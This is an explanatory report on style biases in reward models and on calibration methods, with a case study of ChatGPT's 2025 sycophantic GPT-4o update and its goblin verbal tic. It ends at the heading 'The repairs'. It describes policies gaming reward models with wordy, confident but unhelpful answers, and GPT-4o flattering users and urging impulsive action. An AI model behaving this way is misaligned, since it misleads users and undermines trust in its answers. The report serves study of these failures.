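# Reward-model bias toward response styles, and whether calibration training removes it

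## What a reward model is, and when a preference for a style is a bias

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers for quality. Developers train it on comparisons in which people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They then use its scores to train a chatbot or to choose among a chatbot's answers. Training a chatbot this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it spread after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022.

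Reward models learn unintended preferences from the comparisons they are trained on. Many give extra points to answers that are long, formatted as lists, confidently worded, full of jargon or readily in agreement with the user, and a chatbot trained on those scores acquires the same habits. These are style features, meaning properties of how an answer is expressed. Researchers have tried to remove the extra points, mostly by correcting the comparisons, and often call this calibration. Judging whether they have succeeded is harder than it looks, partly because neither "bias" nor "calibration" has one agreed meaning.

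### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors provided the preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which would predict the next word, has been replaced by a layer that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and answer.

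A rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

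loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same. It approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's, and grows without limit as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. Each pair pushes the scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, so pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin have little effect.

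A reward model's scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, and only the differences between those scores matter. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open language model, reports one reward model's scores on three public collections of preference pairs. The rejected answers in one collection averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in another averaged −4.23. This doesn't show that the rejected answers were better, because the two collections used different prompts.

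Differences are also all that the training sees of an answer's qualities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same main title as Lambert's book, work through the case in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Training then amounts to a logistic regression: for every pair, subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, and find the weights that best predict the choices. (In a real reward model the features are the language model's own internal numbers, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, and training adjusts those as well.)

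Suppose the chosen answer in a pair is both more accurate and longer. We can't tell from that pair whether the person cared about accuracy or length. If the same thing happens in most pairs, length becomes a good predictor of the choice, and because length is easier to detect in a text than accuracy, the reward model attributes some of the preference to length. A feature is spurious if it predicts the choice without itself making the answer better. If a feature never differs between the two answers in any pair, the comparisons can't determine its weight in the regression.

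### What developers do with the scores

The heaviest use is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model under training, writes answers to a stock of prompts; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is not the whole of the objective, which is

expected score − τ × (KL divergence of the policy from the starting model)

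The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and τ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves far enough will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Lambert describes how this problem, called over-optimization, usually develops. The training score keeps climbing while the real quality of the answers rises, peaks and then falls. One of his examples is a policy that learns to write wordy, confident-sounding but unhelpful answers.

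How far a model can safely move from its starting point depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for this and tests it. In the test, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train much smaller reward models. The best achievable gain in true quality grew roughly as the square root of whichever was smaller, the permitted divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Once data is the limit, going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million therefore multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. This is a favourable case, because the large model's judgments were treated as the truth. Human judges who favour lists add an error that more comparisons of the same sort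 would only reinforce.

A developer can also use a reward model's scores without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. According to Lambert, related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. A developer can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more for each prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds two other uses, filtering training data and automated red-teaming, which is the machine search for prompts that draw bad answers. A biased score skews the results in all of these uses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs and uses the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training in place of the score.

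In Amazon's eight-stage training recipe, an example of current practice, Chang and colleagues put reinforcement learning against a reward model last because they considered a learned score easier to game than a test with a definite answer. They used an existing open reward model and reduced its positive scores for excess length, because answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. They also warn that a higher score does not always mean a better answer.

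### When a preference is a bias

A reward model might score a better answer 2.0 and a weaker one 1.0, which gives the better answer a 0.73 probability of winning a comparison. If the weaker answer is then rewritten with headings and bullet points, and the model adds 1.5 for the formatting, the weaker answer scores 2.5 and the better answer's probability falls to 0.38. This is a moderate change in the forecast of human choices, but best-of-N selection between these two candidates goes from always keeping the better answer to always keeping the weaker one.

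A bonus of 1.5 is also large compared with ordinary differences in quality. The labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, that rate would correspond to a typical lead of about 1.6 points for the better response. Giving the formatting bonus to the worse response would nearly cancel that lead.

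The 1.5 points may not be a mistake. Bullet points can make instructions easier to follow, and a reader may reasonably prefer them. Lambert objects to the phrase "just style" for this reason. He argues that style is bound up with the information and has value in itself, and that average users often prefer long, complete answers to terse ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also attributes part of the link between length and score to real informativeness. So not everyone would call a reward model biased merely because it favours some style. The literature uses three standards for deciding when such a preference is a bias.

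The strictest definition, which might be called neutrality, counts any dependence of the score on the feature as bias. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) build their method in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on this definition. They treat a score as the sum of a true reward and a bias term that depends only on the feature, such as length. They then assume that, over a general collection of answer pairs, the true rewards of the two answers are equal on average whatever their lengths. Any average advantage of long answers must then be bias. This assumption simplifies the calculation, but it is a strong one. If the longer answers in a collection really are better on average, the method will treat their merit as bias and remove it too.

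Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compare reward models with human judges instead. They make counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible in a single style feature, and test which version the models and the judges prefer. A model's skew is the share of pairs in which it gives the version with more of the feature a higher score. Under the standard of human parity, this should be close to the share in which people prefer that version, and only the excess is bias. The standard suits questions with no answer key, which are most of what people ask a chatbot, but it is only as reliable as the judges, who may read quickly and mistake length for thoroughness. The human share is also an estimate. It is based on 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair, and with 100 pairs a rate near one half has a standard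 error of about five percentage points.

The remaining standard is based on correctness. Fein and colleagues want to ensure that wordiness alone doesn't make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and they state that their target is "not global length neutrality". They test this on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a padded right answer. A sound reward model should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right one is concise or padded. The test also detects bias against length, and some newer reward models fail it because they penalize length so heavily that they prefer short wrong answers to longer right ones. The test can't be applied to tasks such as writing a poem or a letter of condolence, which have no wrong answer of the required kind.

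The same preference can be a bias by one of these standards and not by another. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote plain answers, for instance on the benefits of exercise, as lists with the same content, and the models they tested preferred the list 89.5 per cent of the time. By neutrality, this is the largest bias they report for any feature. Human judges also liked the lists, and the reward models that the researchers set out to correct favoured them at the same rate, so by human parity those models had no bias. They still differed from the human majority on 12.6 per cent of pairs. The correctness standard can't be applied to these pairs because both answers have the same content. If a list of false benefits outscored a true paragraph, the preference would be a bias by that standard, even if the list misled human readers just as often.

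Whether training has removed a bias therefore depends on the standard used. Training the preference for lists down to 50 per cent succeeds by the neutrality standard but overcorrects by human parity, because the reward model then marks lists down where readers find them useful. Human parity seems the better default for layout and length, which mainly affect the reader's convenience. It is a poor guide to flattery or false confidence, where readers' liking for a response may be what misleads them.

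### Three senses of "calibration"

"Calibration", like "bias", has no settled meaning. Bharadwaj and colleagues call a reward model miscalibrated to the extent that it disagrees with the human majority about counterfactual pairs, so calibrating it means bringing its style preferences into line with people's.

Huang and colleagues use "calibration" to mean correcting scores after the reward model has produced them. They estimate the bias from the average score of answers of similar length and subtract it from each answer's score. This requires no new comparisons or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

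Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use "calibration" to mean that expressed confidence matches correctness, so that about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. They attached a high or a low confidence rating to otherwise identical answers and found that reward models consistently preferred the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. Calibration in this sense can conflict with agreement with people. If human judges prefer a confident tone, a reward model that matches them perfectly will also reward unjustified confidence.

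This report is mainly about calibration training, which corrects the preference data to bring the reward model into agreement with human preferences on style. Researchers add pairs, or reweight and filter the ones they have, until the style feature no longer predicts the winner better than it should, and then train the reward model further. The aim is to give the feature no more weight in the score than it should have. The model learned the spurious feature through regression on preference pairs, and calibration training uses the same regression to correct it, since a pair in which the padded answer loses is evidence that padding is worth less than the earlier pairs suggested.

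## Length and formatting: how a slight lean in human choices becomes a strong one in the scores

Length was the first style feature to cause trouble. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The trained models still learned to write longer summaries, and the team attributed about a third of their larger model's advantage over ordinary supervised training to length. After a correction for length, people still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time, around five points less than before.

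Three years later, length seemed to play a much larger role. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three collections of preference pairs. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, compared by people. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains machine-written dialogues in which a model was told to write a good reply and a bad one. They then trained a policy against each reward model.

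| Collection | Pairs in which the longer answer won | Correlation of score with length | Average answer before and after training (tokens) | Share of the score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, then 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, then 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, then 94 | 27% |

The correlations come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared scores only among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, almost none of the improvement remained. WebGPT's scores also have the strongest correlation with length even though its data has the weakest lean towards long answers, so the size of the lean can't fully explain the correlation.

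The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A panel of simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent. The judges may have favoured longer answers, but that can't explain the whole gain, because taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gained little or nothing on either collection. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive.

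A preference for formatting is at least as easy to teach by accident. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed the formatted answers from a dataset, leaving 71,600 preference pairs, then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won. When these made up 0.7 per cent of the data, about 500 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent of test pairs, and its preference for bold type from 57.5 to 88 per cent. For lists, about 100 pairs were enough to reach 71.5 per cent. The experiment favoured this result because a formatted answer never lost to a plain one anywhere in the training data, whereas the lean in ordinary data is weaker and noisier.

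Removing formatted answers did not solve the problem. A policy trained against the reward model built without the added pairs still used more bold type and lists than before. When Zhang and colleagues discarded formatted answers from the full collection, they lost 57 per cent of the pairs, and the resulting reward model was less accurate. They also tested a reward model that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases. Its preference for lists was 84 per cent, up from 68.5 per cent in the original model.

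These experiments used older models, but later work has found the same biases in newer reward models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on a public collection of preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The model chose the right answer 70.6 per cent of the time when the styles matched and 87.6 per cent when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted. When the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy fell to 42.4 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

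### From 60 per cent to every time

Suppose people compare a long and a short answer of equal quality and choose the long one 60 per cent of the time. Let *d* be the score advantage that a reward model gives the long answer. Its average loss on such pairs is

−0.6 log sigmoid(*d*) − 0.4 log sigmoid(−*d*)

This is smallest where sigmoid(*d*) = 0.6, which gives

*d* = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

The long answer's 0.41 advantage predicts exactly how often people choose it. But best-of-N selection takes the highest-scoring answer, so when two answers are equally good, it picks the long one every time, even though people chose the short one 40 per cent of the time. A lead of 0.01 would have the same effect.

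Reinforcement learning has much the same effect, but gradually. Under the objective described earlier (expected score minus τ times the KL divergence), the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales. This multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by e^(0.41/τ), which is 1.5^(1/τ). If the odds start even and τ is 1, the ideal policy writes the long answer 60 per cent of the time, as often as people choose it. If τ is 0.1, it does so 98 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues used a τ of 0.04, for which the ideal odds are about 25,000 to one. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, but it keeps pushing the odds towards the long answer for as long as it runs.

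That explains the ranking, but the correlation of 0.72 also depends on what else moves the score. Suppose half the answers are long and each of those gets the 0.41 bonus. If differences in real quality alone would give the scores a standard deviation of one point, the correlation between score and length is about 0.2. If that standard deviation is 0.2 points, the correlation rises to about 0.7. A strong correlation may therefore mean that the reward model has learned little besides length.

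The training records in *A Long Way to Go* also support this. For most pairs, the reward model's scores for the two answers stayed nearly equal throughout training. When the model was confident, whether right or wrong, it usually favoured the longer answer. On WebGPT, the trained model agreed with the human choice 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for always picking the longer answer.

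### Two ways for length to earn its weight

Judges may pick the longer answer 60 per cent of the time because they favour length itself, or because they care only about quality and the better answers happen to be longer.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse both routes. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of features and that score gaps are small enough to treat the sigmoid as a straight line. Their proofs concern DPO, but in this setting DPO is the same logistic regression that trains a reward model. Take one quality feature and one length feature, and code each as +1 if the chosen answer has more of it and −1 if the rejected answer does. With DPO's scaling constant set to 1, their general solution reduces to

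weight on length = 2(*L* − *cQ*) / (1 − *c*²)

*L* is the average of the length feature over all pairs, *Q* is the average of the quality feature, and *c* is the average of the product of the two features, which is positive when better answers tend to be longer.

On the direct route, length is unrelated to quality, so *c* is zero. If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time, *L* is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the weight is 0.4, close to the exact value of 0.41.

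Moya and colleagues call the other route leakage, because weight that belongs to quality ends up on the style feature. Suppose people ignore length and pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, and the better answer is longer in two-thirds of pairs. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60 per cent of the time, the same lean as before. Here *Q* is 0.6 and *c* is 1/3, so *L* − *cQ* is exactly zero. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would therefore give length no weight, while one that couldn't measure quality would have only length to use and would give it the full 0.41. Real reward models fall somewhere between, and the worse they measure quality, the more of its weight goes to length.

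Collecting more comparisons from the same source closes neither route. A thousand pairs fix the 60 per cent to within about 1.5 percentage points, and a hundred thousand fix it to within 0.15, so the fitted advantage converges on 0.41 instead of the intended zero. The bound that Moya and colleagues prove for performance after training has the same structure. One part is estimation error, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs. The other depends on how far the link between style and quality has shifted since training, and extra data doesn't reduce it. Their plain-language account, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, describes an experiment in which they trained a small neural network and then reversed the link. The network's accuracy after the reversal stayed at about 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000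 pairs to 128,000. As a remedy, they propose ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in style.

The bound also implies that a weight on length does no harm as long as better answers are longer, since length is then a useful guide to quality. Training a policy is likely to break this link between length and quality, because the policy can lengthen an answer without improving it.

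### Memorized exceptions and open-ended prompts

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) suggests that a reward model mostly memorizes the pairs that go against its bias toward longer answers, those in which the shorter answer won, rather than learning from them. The study used two collections of human choices, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with about 137,000. For each collection, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, arranged so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it five times. They measured memorization as the average probability that models trained on a pair gave to the human choice, minus the average from models trained without that pair. Then they looked for features of the answers that predicted the difference.

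On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on length and complexity. They predicted the winner well when it was the longer answer, but predicted the exceptions correctly mainly when those exact pairs had been in training. The models also generalized readily to answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization. Good accuracy on the training pairs is therefore poor evidence that a bias has gone, since a model can memorize individual exceptions and still be biased on new pairs.

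Much of the memorization involved pairs with a clear preference, which hardly needed memorizing. In both collections, a large gap between the two answers' ratings was a dominant predictor of how well a model did on pairs from its training data, but a much weaker predictor for unseen pairs. An ideal reward model would apply general rules to the obvious pairs and memorize the subtle ones. The models also learned incidental patterns from how the data was collected. PRISM contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the reward models learned to favour the characteristic style of the popular ones. In Community, they memorized choices by less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

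These associations don't establish what causes a score, and estimates from five held-out runs per pair are noisy. The main experiments used a small model with one billion parameters, but a reduced version using a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

How much a policy exploits a reward model's bias toward longer answers depends partly on the policy's training prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained copies of one language model against a single reward model with different sets of prompts: competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields, open-ended chat, or a mixture. The more open-ended the training prompts, the longer the policy's later answers to general requests. This makes sense because a chat prompt leaves far more room than a mathematics problem for answers that differ in style.

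But the longer answers weren't simply worse. Yin and colleagues compared the chat-trained policy with one trained on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker scored the final answers. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, with results adjusted for length and formatting, the chat-trained policy won 77.0 per cent of its comparisons with a reference model, and the mathematics-trained policy won 62.8 per cent. Growth in length during training is therefore a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't show how much bias there is.

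### When length is wanted

Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the length bias by discarding pairs in which the longer answer won until long and short answers won equally often. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but accuracy also fell, to 52.6 per cent on WebGPT, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The best outcome was on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, fewer than at the start, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57 per cent of the time.

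Balancing can also go too far and introduce a penalty for length that nobody wanted. In the earlier example, people choose on quality alone and the better answer is longer in two-thirds of pairs. To balance the data, a developer must discard a third of the pairs that the longer answer won. In the remaining pairs, the better answer wins 73 per cent of the time when it is longer and 86 per cent of the time when it is shorter. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would have given length no weight before the balancing, but would now subtract 0.41 points from the longer answer.

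Another approach keeps all the pairs but splits the score into two parts. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model one output layer for quality and another for length. Training fits the sum of the two outputs to the human choices, while an extra loss pushes the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output not to. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output alone. This almost eliminated the quality score's correlation with length, and the resulting policies did better than others at a given answer length. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting and reduced the preference for bold type from 89 to 54.5 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

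Both corrections treat length as equally suspect on every prompt, even though a user may want a long answer when asking for a patient explanation and only a sentence when asking what makes garlic hot. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* and developed adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM) to address it. They kept the separate quality and length outputs and added a third that takes only the prompt as input and sets how much the length output should count. They compared the methods on WebGPT.

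| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures on "length-sensitive" pairs | Failures on "length-neutral" pairs | Average answer length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the failures on pairs meant to represent prompts that call for length. But Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by a separate judgement of what each prompt required. Any model that stops favouring length will therefore do worse on pairs that the longer answer won, whether or not the length was useful. Overall accuracy has a similar weakness, because the test choices come from the same source as the training choices and share the same lean.

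With GPT-4o as judge, the trained ODIN policy won 26 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 40 per cent on length-sensitive prompts, but won 30 per cent and lost 22 per cent on length-neutral ones. The ALBM policy won on both, by 40 to 30 and 34 to 26. These results support the objection, although the judge may be biased, since Zhang and colleagues found that the earlier GPT-4 generally favoured long and formatted answers more strongly than people did.

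A better test would start from what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) does this with 1,097 sets of four answers to the same task, written to differ in conciseness, formality, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each answer is paired with a prompt written to make it the most suitable of the four. In one set, a terse, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a long, chatty one suits a request for help explaining the term to teenagers at a workshop. A reward model that always favors long answers, or always favors short ones, must get some of these wrong.

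Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the best chose the more suitable answer in 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When a model had to pick the right answer from all four, the highest score was 49 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing. The answers differ in several respects at once, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how much of the failure is due to length. The results show that current reward models often overlook an explicit request for a style, which a uniform correction for length would not fix.

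## Two cases in ChatGPT: flattery in 2025 and goblins in 2026

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which rewards changed ChatGPT's style. An update in April 2025 made it flatter its users, and later that year it began to mention goblins. Almost everything known about the causes comes from OpenAI, which gave hardly any figures for the first case and a handful for the second.

### The GPT-4o update

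In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users mostly talked to GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update intended to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. Besides praising users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A few days later, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called this explanation "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

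OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The company hasn't published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.8. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.37 points. If the primary signal's share drops to 60 per cent, flattery raises the combined score by 0.02 points, although neither signal has changed. As with length, even a small advantage is enough for training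 to reinforce flattery.

Thumbs data also differs from paid labellers' comparisons. The users giving the ratings are the ones being flattered. They usually see one answer rather than two, and they often react before they could know whether the advice was good.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on its offline evaluations, fixed sets of test prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. OpenAI went with the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it has since called wrong.

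The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, so the training had directly raised one of the measures used to judge the update. The update would also have done well on the human parity standard, since the people who tried it apparently approved of it.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

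The evidence that the thumbs signal caused the flattery is fairly weak. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". Withdrawing the whole update couldn't show which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two, and it reports no such experiment.

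The withdrawal also did not correct a bias in the sense of this report, because it brought back an older model with whatever tendency to flatter it already had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. In its system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model, the company claimed significant advances in minimizing sycophancy. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, from September 2026, quotes users who complain that the flattery is as bad as ever, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. A month later, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, OpenAI was putting growing emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

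### Goblins

The second case began after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase caused little alarm at this stage.

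The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time the company found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, and one of them, Nerdy, used a system prompt to make the model a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions, which made the word about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

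This concentration doesn't show that training caused the goblins, because a prompt that asks for playful language may well produce them by itself. OpenAI therefore looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. If the tasks had differed, a reward that scored fantasy stories highly would have appeared to favour goblins.

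The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This is a percentage of datasets, not of individual cases, and a dataset counts as positive however small the average advantage. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 of them positive. If creatures had no effect on the reward and the 21 datasets were independent, a split at least that favourable to creatures would come up by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. The preference is therefore probably real, but its strength is unknown because OpenAI doesn't report the size of the advantage.

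It is also unclear which feature of the answers raised the reward. The audit did not use counterfactual pairs, and two answers to the same task can differ in many ways besides a goblin. An answer with a goblin metaphor is probably more playful in general, and this signal was supposed to reward playfulness. The goblins may not have raised the score themselves, but only appeared in answers whose playfulness did, which would be a case of the leakage that Moya and colleagues analysed for length. OpenAI could test this by replacing the goblin in each answer with a duller comparison and scoring the answer again. If the score stayed the same, a correction aimed at the word would not address the cause, and the reward could still encourage other playful mannerisms. The company also doesn't say whether the Nerdy signal came from a reward model trained on human comparisons or from a language model with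 written instructions.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in answers written without it. The same model writes answers for all of ChatGPT's personalities, so training that makes a word more probable under one prompt changes weights the model also uses under the others. Throughout training, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

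The same relative increase can leave very different absolute rates. If goblin mentions rise from 1 to 4 per cent of answers under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.01 to 0.04 per cent elsewhere, both rates have quadrupled, but a user who never chose Nerdy would still rarely see one. Proportional spread of this kind is compatible with the 78-fold difference in ChatGPT's actual traffic.

The habit could then grow through the training data. In OpenAI's account, the reward favoured a playful style and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model used it more often in the answers it wrote during training. The company used some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A model trained on those examples uses the tic more readily before any reward is applied, and it produces more examples of it for the next round.

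This loop weakens the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a policy close to the model it started from. In an invented example, each round of reinforcement learning triples the share of answers containing a goblin, and the first round raises it from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the next model learns to imitate those answers faithfully, it starts at 3 in 1,000, and the penalty keeps it close to that higher rate. After three rounds the share is 27 in 1,000, although no single round moved the model far from where that round began. Real fine-tuning data mixes many sources, which would slow the growth.

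OpenAI's evidence for the loop is a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI gives no counts and doesn't report training a model without those examples to see how much the habit weakened. There is some indirect evidence in that GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so by then the habit didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt. This could be due to the fine-tuning data, direct transfer from the Nerdy reward, or both, since GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause.

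An experiment outside OpenAI suggests that the system prompt used in training affects how far such a habit spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on answers that mentioned goblins, using one fixed system prompt at a time, and then tested them under both that prompt and others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of its answers to that prompt and 39 per cent of its answers to the others. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt similar to Nerdy, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

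The gap shrank if the models had already been trained on something else without a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this by teaching the goblin habit without a system prompt, then teaching sycophancy under other prompts. The sycophancy spread more widely than it did without the goblin stage, and its gap fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. They explain that all prompts share a default persona, so training that alters it affects behavior under every prompt, and that earlier training can draw the other personas closer to it. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they bear more directly on the later part of OpenAI's loop than on the reward that started it.

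### The repairs

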